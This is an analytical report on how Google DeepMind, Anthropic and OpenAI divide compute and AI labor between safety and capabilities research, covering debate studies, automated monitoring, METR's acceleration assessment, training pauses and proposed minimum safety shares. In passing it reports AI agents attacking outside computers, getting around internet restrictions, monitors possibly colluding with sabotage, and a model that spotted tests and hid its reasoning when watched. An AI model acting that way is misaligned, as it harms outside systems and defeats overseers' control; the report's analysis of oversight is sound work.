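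Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with both human and AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In experiments with 507 participants, non-experts chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (guessing would get 50 percent), and a weighted vote among several people reached 65.3 percent. Consultancy produced no improvement. Among the AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

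AI judges are therefore a doubtful substitute for people in these experiments, and both Google DeepMind studies used only AI judges. Both studies also used questions with known answers. Kenton and colleagues say persuasive but wrong arguments may be much harder to catch when there is no known answer, as in much of alignment research, and they list such tasks as future work.

### Tool, supervisor or researcher

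Alignment researchers can rely on AI to different degrees, by using it as a tool, letting it supervise other AI, or handing it the research itself. Google DeepMind's documents show extensive use of AI as a tool and a growing dependence on it as a supervisor, but say little about AI doing the research itself.

Google DeepMind's safety staff clearly use AI as a tool. According to *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026), the team allows coding agents in all its engineering interviews and expects most candidates who decline to use them to fail. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes agents that quickly tell researchers how a new training technique has changed a model's behavior. The team has also built Gram, an automated auditing system based on Petri, the tool Anthropic uses. But Shah and Farquhar are unsure that automated audits matter for existential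 safety, whereas Leike relies on them heavily.

The plan relies on AI most for supervision. In 2025, Shah and colleagues proposed to train models with amplified oversight and then treat them as untrusted insiders in case the training failed. AI monitors that need little compute would check everything a model did and pass suspicious cases to more capable monitors. By July 2026, the company had built monitoring into agents it used internally, and the team expected safety to depend on such controls in the near future. Most of its work on amplified oversight was on debate experiments.

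A misaligned AI monitor might deliberately ignore another model's sabotage, so Shah and colleagues wanted any safety argument based on monitoring to account for possible collusion. People may also trust an AI assistant too much. In one of the team's studies, AI-gathered evidence helped people check facts, but also showing them the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them less accurate.

The documents contain much less evidence that Google DeepMind plans to use AI as the researcher. The 2025 plan by Shah and colleagues did not try to cover a future in which automated researchers develop the safety methods. In 2026, Shah and Farquhar described a line of work called Deep Alignment, partly meant for the possibility that Gemini models will soon drive AI research. The team had previously avoided working on Gemini's current problems because they seemed a poor guide to future risks. It now thinks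 today's models resemble the ones that will speed up research, and it works with the Gemini teams to align current models. This work may make a future automated researcher safer to use, but it doesn't commit Google DeepMind to using one for alignment research.

Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an outside directory of safety research, lists a group called "ASAT eng (automated alignment research)". The name suggests a dedicated program, but Shah and Farquhar do not mention it in either July post. They also do not report an experiment like Anthropic's, in which agents proposed and tested alignment methods themselves.

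### A plan without a public promise

None of these documents gives a share of compute for alignment, the size of the team, or a deadline. In a hiring post, Farquhar and Shah offer recruits "substantial amounts of compute" and say the team has significant support from the company's leaders. They had an obvious reason to be encouraging, and neither statement is specific enough for an outsider to check.

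The plan itself partly explains why Google DeepMind has no deadline. Shah and colleagues thought powerful AI might arrive by 2030 but were very unsure, so they chose methods that developers could add to ordinary training at short notice. This suits an uncertain schedule better than OpenAI's four-year goal did. But outsiders could judge OpenAI's goal by its date, and they have no comparable way to tell whether Google DeepMind would be ready if it suddenly had to be.

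Because Google DeepMind has not promised alignment a fixed share of its resources, managers can shift effort in response to research results. The team abandoned most of its work on sparse autoencoders after disappointing results, and moved people toward Gemini as models improved. Fixed allocations to particular projects would have made these changes harder, though an allocation to alignment as a whole would not necessarily have done so. Deep Alignment would also be difficult to count toward a promised share, since the same work may make Gemini both safer and a better product.

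Like Anthropic's researchers, Google DeepMind's team has no pledge to cite if the company's priorities change, so the team would bear the consequences. If the company halved the team's compute next year, outsiders could not tell from any published figure. The company's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out when dangerous capabilities require stronger safeguards, gives it a reason to fund some of this work in advance but does not set a research budget.

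### What Alphabet's money changes

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, so unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it does not have to persuade outside investors to pay for each new model. In principle, it could delay a model or spend heavily on research with no commercial use without risking its survival. For years it was under no pressure to contribute to Google's profits, according to *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026).

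That changed after ChatGPT's success, and the laboratory is now central to rebuilding Google's main products. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told Albergotti in January 2026 that it had to "balance serving with training" because so many people now used its models. Safety research needs the same chips, and although Alphabet can buy more than a start-up could, it also has more products that use them.

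Google DeepMind is also under pressure from rivals. Infobae's *Demis Hassabis, CEO de Google DeepMind* (2026) quotes Hassabis as saying that he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer, and that a frantic race between companies and countries makes scientific rigor difficult. In September, Shah and a colleague, Anca Dragan, warned that competition may weaken companies' incentive to keep models transparent, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. They saw a worrying decline in how much of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning people could follow, and thought regulation could help. Reasoning that people can't follow is a problem for Google DeepMind too, because its monitoring also depends heavily on models writing out their reasoning.

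Ownership by a large company also limits what a laboratory can promise. Mowshowitz's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* covers the resignation of Alex Turner, one of the main contributors to the 2025 safety plan. Turner says he tried and failed to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. According to Mowshowitz, Hassabis had sold DeepMind to Google on condition that nothing like this would happen. If so, the terms of the sale did not bind Google permanently, and an informal understanding about compute for safety would be even easier for Google to set aside.

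### Hassabis on slowing down

During 2026, Hassabis became more specific about slowing down AI. In January he told Albergotti that shortages of memory chips and other parts were holding AI back, and that this unplanned delay "may be a good thing" because society had so much left to work out.

In July Hassabis proposed a US standards body for the most advanced models. Developers would give the body each new model 30 days before launch, and if it found major risks, the leading companies could coordinate a slowdown, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. Nate Soares, whom Mowshowitz quotes, complained that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once a model proved dangerous. A coordinated slowdown is at least the start of a plan, though it leaves open who could order the slowdown and how long it would last.

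When Amodei called for slower progress in a September essay, Hassabis said it pointed in the right direction but that details remained to be settled. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg said the idea was worth considering and that capabilities must not get ahead of safety. On December 1, Hassabis publicly agreed with the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, that regulating AI is important (IT之家, *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险*, 2026).

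Hassabis did not promise in any of these statements that Google DeepMind would slow down alone. One reason, given in the 2025 plan, is that restraint by one developer may achieve little if a careless one races ahead. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally.

Under his proposal, companies building the most advanced models would also have to devote resources to safety research, according to Infobae's *Google pide un marco regulatorio global para prevenir desastres* (2026). Google DeepMind already does this voluntarily. The proposal would require all its main American competitors to do it too, so that no company could gain an advantage by devoting nothing to safety. But the article mentions no minimum, and without one a company could comply while giving safety a tiny share of its compute.

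## Published figures on compute and AI labor for safety

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides the closest thing to a published figure for the share of compute that goes to safety research. It appeared on September 17, 2026, five days after Amodei called for slower progress. It covers how much of the company's AI research and development (R&D) is done by AI systems, how well people can oversee those systems, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic calls the numbers a snapshot and expects them to change if companies coordinate a slowdown.

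### Six percent and twelve percent

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI R&D from July 13 to July 20. It counted work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations as safety work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). This category is broader than alignment research, because some evaluations test whether people could misuse a model.

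In another respect, the 6 percent figure is probably too low. Anthropic counted compute that advanced safety and capabilities equally as capability work, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company called its estimates conservative for that reason. Outsiders can't tell whether alignment research got more or less than 6 percent without knowing how much compute served both purposes equally and how much of the 6 percent went to evaluations of misuse.

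A single week is also a small sample, because a large training run that starts that week would lower safety's share even if nobody had cut safety research. The week came two months before Amodei's call for a slowdown and four months before Anthropic moved more staff to safety, so the share may have changed since.

Anthropic adds that safety research often needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a low share of compute is compatible with a larger share of staff or of management's attention. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) repeats this caution. The point is fair, but Anthropic could easily have given a headcount as well.

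Anthropic also gave a second figure, about 12 percent, but press accounts differ on what it measures. Soni describes it as safety's share of the compute for research that AI itself carried out, as do Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Infobae and the Israeli newspaper Globes, in *אנתרופיק מציגה*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, published five weeks later, instead reported that AI-driven work made up 12 percent of all R&D compute.

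The first reading is almost certainly right. Four outlets reached it within a day or so of the announcement, and it also explains a looser account in Bloomberg. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. That range makes sense only if both numbers are safety shares. But the article presents a share of R&D compute as a share of all the company's compute, and describes safety research as monitoring.

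If the AI-driven compute is part of the R&D total, a unit of safety compute was about twice as likely to be AI-driven as a unit of capabilities compute, whatever share of the total was AI-driven. For example, if AI-driven research used 25 of every 100 units of R&D compute, safety would have received 12 percent of those, or 3 units. The other 3 of safety's 6 units would have been 4 percent of the remaining 75. Under the same assumption, AI-driven research can't have used much more than half of the R&D compute, because 12 percent of 50 units is already 6.

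In that week at least, safety received a larger share of Anthropic's AI labor than of the company's R&D compute as a whole, which is mildly encouraging for the plan to automate alignment research. The difference is probably because the largest training runs use enormous numbers of chips and count as capability work. About 88 percent of the compute for AI-driven research still went to work other than safety.

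### The work that Claude leads

Anthropic measures AI labor separately, with a prototype it calls the R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI is not used, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. At AL3, AI collaborates, doing large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

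To build the index, Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

By this measure, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work, including that 26 percent, was at AL3 or above. None had reached AL5.

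The rise is so steep that changes in Anthropic's record-keeping are unlikely to explain it all. But Claude rated its own contribution, and copies of one model may share a tendency to over- or underrate it. The index also measures how a company does its work, not how much the work achieves, so leading a quarter of the tasks could produce much more or much less than a quarter of the progress, depending on which tasks they are. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates from the trend that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to hand over than the first quarter.

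The 26 percent covers capabilities and safety research together. It can't be combined with the 12 percent to estimate how much of Anthropic's work is Claude-led safety research, because one figure is a share of tasks and the other a share of chips. An agent might write a whole analysis using very little compute, then start a training run that uses thousands of times more.

Anthropic also reported how it oversees its AI labor, and AI does most of that oversight. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor screened every action before the agent could carry it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or at least 21,000. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks. Staff saw about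 50 of those a week, or roughly one in 2,000.

Anthropic plans to publish these measurements regularly and to let outside evaluators working inside the company monitor them. Until that monitoring begins, Anthropic is the only source for the safety shares.

### Why OpenAI's percentages are not comparable

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that the company had moved 5 to 10 percent of its compute toward safety. He did not give the share that safety had before, so the new total is unclear. It would be 8 to 13 percent if safety started with 3 percent, and 15 to 20 percent if it started with 10.

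The other figure is the compute used by the monitoring that OpenAI expanded in August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the system reads models' chains of thought, uses classifiers to watch their internal states, and passes anything suspicious to an automated investigator that can alert staff. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and stops the run if staff can't clear the flag in that time. The company said the monitoring uses compute equal to "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored", where inference means running a model rather than training it.

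The monitoring system covers training and evaluations with tools for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above, and all inference with Astra. OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its total compute this covers. The number is also unrelated to the 20 percent OpenAI pledged in 2023. That pledge was for research, whereas monitoring may stop a dangerous agent but does not by itself show how to build a safer one.

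| Figure | What it counts | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, about 6% | Safety work, July 13–20 | Compute for AI R&D |
| Anthropic, about 12% | Safety work, July 13–20 | Compute for AI-driven R&D |
| Anthropic, 26% | Work that Claude leads, August | AI R&D tasks |
| OpenAI, 5 to 10% | Compute moved toward safety | OpenAI's compute, with no starting level |
| OpenAI, about 20% | Added cost of monitoring | The inference compute it monitors |

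Ranking these percentages would be misleading because they are shares of different totals. For example, a hypothetical company might have 100 units of compute, use 60 for R&D and 40 to serve customers, and monitor 15 units of inference. Six percent of its R&D compute is 3.6 units, while a 20 percent monitoring overhead is 3 units. Moving 5 to 10 percent of all its compute toward safety would add 5 to 10 units, or 3 to 6 if the percentage referred only to R&D compute. The largest percentage in this example represents the least compute, but a different split between research, customers and monitoring would change the order.

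*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) divides compute into serving customers, safeguards, research and idle chips. If companies reported their figures this way, the percentages would at least have the same base. The figures published so far do not show whether OpenAI or Anthropic devotes more to alignment research, and Google DeepMind has not published a comparable figure.

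### METR's study of Anthropic

The best outside evidence about AI labor inside a frontier company comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and concerns how much that labor speeds up research. METR is funded by donations and does not take payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

In a February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating R&D. METR reviewed the argument and found that the evidence did not support it. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a no. More fundamentally, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long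 before automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

Anthropic then gave METR far more access. From August 12 to October 29, METR examined scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, headcounts, internal surveys and spending on AI agents, and conducted about 15 interviews. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5.

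METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 times in documents for its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that the public had not seen.

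METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from Anthropic increasing its training compute faster than before. It attributed most of the acceleration, very roughly 80 percent, to the use of AI in research. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped as an assistant and rarely contributed on its own. This is consistent with the 26 percent in Anthropic's index, because a person still supervises the work that Claude leads.

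The staff's own estimates were far higher. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people using the most capable internal model estimated in informal Slack polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Respondents had put little effort into them, and someone who finishes their own tasks 12 times as fast may still have to wait for chips or colleagues.

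METR also listed reasons its main estimate might be wrong. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. The index also favors tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. This second caveat is particularly important for alignment, because a doubling in the rate of progress on well-specified tasks is little evidence of a doubling on the fuzzy tasks that Leike's team struggled with in 2025.

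Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. Helping other developers go faster is a real danger if METR is right, but the redactions also prevent the public from testing the claim it has most reason to worry about.

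METR read public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. But the policy's definition of a highly capable model uses the pace of 2018 to 2024 as its baseline, while METR used a later one. McCandlish promised a separate report on where the company stood.

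### How much of the acceleration was compute

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Companies also use compute for experiments, however, and a post on the forum LessWrong argues that this explains much of what METR credits to AI. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by an AI, summarizes the argument. It starts from a formula that the post takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

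research progress = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labor means effective labor, so AI that makes every researcher twice as productive doubles it. With the same chips, the rate of progress rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Each additional chip also becomes more useful, because researchers have more ideas to test. In this formula, the progress gained from one more chip depends on the ratio of labor to compute, so that gain returns to its old level only once compute has doubled too. A company that can buy chips at a steady price should therefore double its research compute, which raises the rate of progress by another factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37, and doubles it overall.

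Labor would get 55 percent of the credit and compute 45 percent. Applying this split to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to research compute, and leaves 20 percent unexplained. Some remarks by Anthropic's staff fit this account. One employee said that people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked, and another said that code was no longer a bottleneck but ideas and compute still were.

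The argument depends on how fast the cost of each additional chip rises. If Anthropic has to take chips from paying customers or from its main training runs, each one costs more than the last, so the company will buy fewer and AI deserves more of the credit. By the post's calculation, AI's share reaches 80 percent only if the cost of another chip rises about 2.5 times with each doubling of research compute. If labor and compute are harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes, AI's share stays below 75 percent even when the cost rises fourfold. Anthropic might also have been slow to move its chips, but it would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year, which the post considers implausible for a company that watches compute so closely.

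METR's figure could still be right if labor has a different weight, but there is little evidence that it does. Epoch AI estimates that staff cost less than research compute. If companies spend on each in proportion to what it contributes, the exponent on labor should be lower than 0.55. An earlier METR note is consistent with Greenblatt's number, however. Published in July, it included a guess that Anthropic's overall R&D would double in speed when its researchers became about 3.5 times as productive (METR, 2026). An exponent of 0.55 gives the same result with compute held fixed, since 3.5^0.55 is almost exactly 2. On the same assumption, the twelvefold gains in the Slack polls would have made research nearly four times as fast, which is well above METR's range.

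METR may have credited AI with everything that AI made worthwhile, including the extra experiments. That is a reasonable way to answer whether the acceleration would have happened without AI, but it gives the wrong number for what would happen if AI improved without additional chips. A safety team may be in that position. If AI doubles the productivity of all a company's researchers but only the capabilities teams get twice the chips, capabilities research becomes twice as fast and safety research becomes 1.46 times as fast.

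### Why equal speed-ups do not help

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether automation will accelerate capabilities more than safety, and proposes metrics that companies could collect to find out. If AI multiplies effective labor in both fields by the same factor, K, progress in each is K^0.55 times as fast, so the ratio between them stays the same.

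Speeding up safety and capabilities research equally may leave the world less prepared for dangerous capabilities. If AI makes both twice as fast, researchers will have done the same amount of safety work by the time the next dangerous capability arrives, but in half the time. Whatever AI does not speed up will then fall behind, including the writing of regulations, outside review of models, and experience of how people use them.

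To change the balance, a company has to treat the two fields differently. It can give safety researchers better agents, find safety problems that AI is especially good at solving, or move compute to safety. The effect of moving compute is the easiest to calculate.

### What doubling the safety share would do

The same formula applies to a hypothetical company that has 100 units of research compute, 6 for safety and 94 for capabilities. The company moves 6 units from capabilities to safety and keeps labor in both fields fixed. The resulting 12 units for safety are unrelated to Anthropic's 12 percent.

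- Safety research: (12 / 6)^0.45 ≈ 1.37, so it goes about 37 percent faster.
- Capabilities research: (88 / 94)^0.45 ≈ 0.97, so it goes about 3 percent slower.

The effects are so unequal because moving 6 units doubles the safety budget but cuts the capabilities budget by only about a sixteenth. At the slower rate, a year's worth of capabilities progress would take about 11 days longer. The table shows the same calculation for larger transfers.

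| Safety compute, of 100 units | Speed of safety research | Speed of capabilities research |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 1.37 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 1.72 | 0.93 |
| 30 | 2.06 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 2.60 | 0.75 |

Each extra unit speeds up safety research less than the one before and slows capabilities research more. Doubling the speed of safety research would take about 28 units and slow capabilities research by about 11 percent. These proportional effects would be the same if AI sped up both kinds of research equally. If AI had already doubled the speed of both, moving from 6 to 12 units would leave safety research at about 2.7 times its original speed and capabilities research at 1.9 times.

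The formula is a rough description of AI research in general, and the exponent for safety may be quite different. Some interpretability work needs many chips, while writing about how a future model might deceive its developers needs hardly any. With an exponent of 0.2 instead of 0.45, doubling safety's compute would speed up safety research by only 15 percent.

Holding labor fixed has the opposite effect. AI labor runs on compute, so a transfer of chips can add researchers as well as experiments. As a company automates more of its research, its division of compute increasingly determines its division of labor. At the extreme, if AI did all the work in both fields and its labor grew in proportion to the compute it received, the two exponents would add up to 1. Doubling safety's compute would then double the speed of safety research and slow capabilities research by about 6 percent. Anthropic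 is somewhere between fixed labor and full automation, since Claude leads some of the work but people supervise all of it.

The model also treats capabilities and safety research as separate, though each affects the other. Better AI models make better research assistants, so slowing capabilities research may eventually slow safety research too. Some safety research makes products more useful, and the added revenue can pay for more chips. A company with a comfortable lead may also accept an 11-day delay more readily than one that expects a competitor to release a better model that week.

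Faster research also doesn't necessarily make a model safer. In the formula, a wrong result that persuades its reviewers counts as much as a correct one. If the people who check the work were already overloaded, doubling the chips for safety research could mainly add to their backlog.

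## Delays, pauses and minimum shares

A company can help safety research keep up by giving it more resources or by slowing capabilities research. Anthropic announced measures of both kinds on November 30, 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the size of AI's risks depends on how companies build it and how societies govern it, then described what Anthropic had changed and what he wanted the law to require.

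### Six weeks and 14 days

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the initial training of its next model, from November to January so that it has time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue, and that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. The delay means a later model in a close race. According to Mathur, Amodei thinks leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

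How much a delay helps alignment depends heavily on what the company does with its chips while it waits, since the delay does not by itself give alignment researchers any. By Greenblatt's formula for research progress, if a company with 94 units of compute for capabilities and 6 for safety moved 20 units to safety for a year, safety research would go nearly twice as fast, and a year's worth of capabilities progress would take about six weeks longer. Anthropic gave up less than this, since delaying one training run does not stop all its capabilities research.

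Moving staff helps more directly. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees out of its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. In six weeks, 100 people can do about 12 person-years of work. However, the employees' new projects cover security, monitoring and safeguards as well as alignment, and the published numbers don't separate alignment from the rest.

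When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The main purpose is to give people time to study the model before it is used to build its successor. Security and safety researchers may use it immediately if Anthropic judges it safe for internal work, which would give them a better assistant than capabilities researchers have during those two weeks. No earlier commitment by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind reserved the best AI labor for safety, even briefly.

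The value of this head start depends on how often new models appear. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 and its Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 models on November 9, 48 days later. If a new model advanced the frontier every 48 days, capabilities researchers would be one model behind for 29 percent of the time. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. At that pace, they would always be at least one model behind. The voluntary version is a small burden on Anthropic because capabilities researchers can keep using the previous model.

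Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that the models had not met the company's standards for more capable systems, and that Anthropic limited its own use of one model while testing continued. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic is holding the release until it has better classifiers for detecting misuse. The delay therefore costs the company sales but does little for alignment research.

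The limits that Altman endorsed at the end of November, based on Pachocki's perplexity measure, concerned the pace of the whole field. They could give safety researchers more time with each generation of models, but would slow improvement for every company that accepted them. They would not determine how companies used their chips. A company could stay within the limits by moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, because much of the resulting improvement in reasoning would not show up in perplexity.

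### The pauses of August and September

Both companies had already paused some work that summer, after AI agents in training or testing attacked computers outside the companies. In its post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and had held back its largest planned run until August 28. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) says OpenAI used the pause to tighten security and run more safety tests. Anthropic reported on August 31 that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

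OpenAI stopped work again in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. This time the company paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models until it had added safeguards. It also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Training evidently resumed, since OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

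More testing did not settle whether GPT-6 Astra was safe. The model recognized that it was being tested about half the time, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. According to 80,000 Hours, the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A pause gives researchers time to look for problems, but it does not commit the company to act on what they find, or to wait if the results are inconclusive.

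Most of the published results of these pauses concern security and monitoring. OpenAI expanded its monitoring in August, and when it restricted work on Astra-class models, most of the freed chips went to other models. In November, Anthropic reported fixing more than 18,000 internal security issues. It set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and began replacing outside software with its own. This work protects alignment indirectly, because someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards, but it does not show how to align a more capable successor.

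Anthropic did describe some alignment work. The company was improving its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data, and checking whether major new algorithms were safe and easy to monitor before using them in training. That should help align the next Claude, but it is less clear that any of the time went to building or testing an automated alignment researcher.

### Minimum shares of compute

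In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and capabilities had to advance more slowly so that prevention could keep up. He thought "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it for alignment. Anthropic's six-week delay is 6 to 12 percent of that time.

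The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the co-founder's proposal. Companies would first give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian states.

The most detailed proposal for dividing the compute appears in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. It suggests requiring each leading company to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capabilities research. Companies could still earn revenue, and they could donate safety compute to nonprofits instead of using it themselves. They would agree not to train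 on customer data or buy data from outside AI systems, so that they couldn't use customers to get around the limit on capabilities research.

A regulator would find it hard to tell safety research from capabilities research, partly because companies know more about their own work. The group would therefore have auditors check that companies published the code and results from the safety compute. A company could still use that compute for capabilities research, but it would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its rivals. Having to publish may discourage researchers from testing safety methods on secret production code, which would make their work less relevant to real products. The group would start with a minimum share of about 5 percent, low enough to be tolerable even if companies wasted all of it on capabilities, and raise it once the rules worked.

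Dean and Larsen explain how outsiders could check such shares. Companies would log every job on their chips, with its owner, the data it used and, for inference, the model. People and AI classifiers would sort the jobs, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for a third party to audit. Each disclosure would also describe about 30 projects that the company counted as non-capabilities work, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of that compute actually went to capabilities, the sample would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabeled project. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be 45 percent. Someone would still have to recognize from the description that the project was mislabeled.

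In their invented example of a company that isn't slowing down, capabilities research takes 66 percent of compute and other research takes 4 percent. Suppose that all of the 4 percent is safety research, and that the company then adopts the AI Futures Project's shares. The group assumes that safety work would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on capabilities research. By Greenblatt's formula, with labor fixed, safety research would run 2.3 times as fast as before, and capabilities research would run at about 43 percent of its old speed. If AI did all the work, capabilities research would slow to about 15 percent of its old speed.

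Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could verify a slowdown if companies were trying hard to evade it. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, the error would exceed the share the AI Futures Project would leave for capabilities research, so a company could double its capabilities budget without clearly failing an audit.

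Another weakness of fixed shares, according to the AI Futures Project, is that they gain most of their extra time while AI is still fairly weak, although time is more valuable later, when the dangers are greater and AI can do more alignment research. One alternative is to let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, ideally with an exception for safety. This rule would slow progress most when each new model greatly accelerates research. It would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or align its successor to itself. In the long run, the group would prefer to limit each company's estimated risk, but it warns that companies would pressure whoever made the estimates.

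### When one method does both

Suppose a company develops a training method that makes a coding agent admit when it has failed to finish a task. This is alignment research, because the agent becomes more honest about its work. The method also makes the agent more useful to customers and to capabilities researchers, who no longer waste days building on code that doesn't work.

| Rule | How it treats the method |
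|---|---|
| Dean and Larsen's reports | Capabilities, because the method has some positive effect on capabilities |
| AI Futures Project's safety minimum | Safety, if the company publishes the code and results |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Exempt, if Anthropic considers it safety work |

Dean and Larsen's rule is the hardest to exploit. But under a limit on capabilities research, using chips for the method would leave fewer for other capabilities work, so the company would have a reason to neglect alignment research that also improves its products. Pachocki's examples suggest that some of the most successful alignment research so far is of this kind. The publication rule avoids that problem but gives the method to competitors, including foreign ones that the rule doesn't bind. Anthropic's exemption avoids both problems but leaves the decision to the company that benefits.

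A cap on capabilities research and a minimum for safety research don't need to use the same definitions. A cap works best with a broad definition of capabilities research, because a narrow one would let companies evade it. But the cap would not ensure any alignment research, since a company could meet it by serving more customers or leaving chips idle. The minimum would have to count some work that improves products, so publication or close auditing matters more for the minimum than for the cap.

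### Who should pay for safety compute

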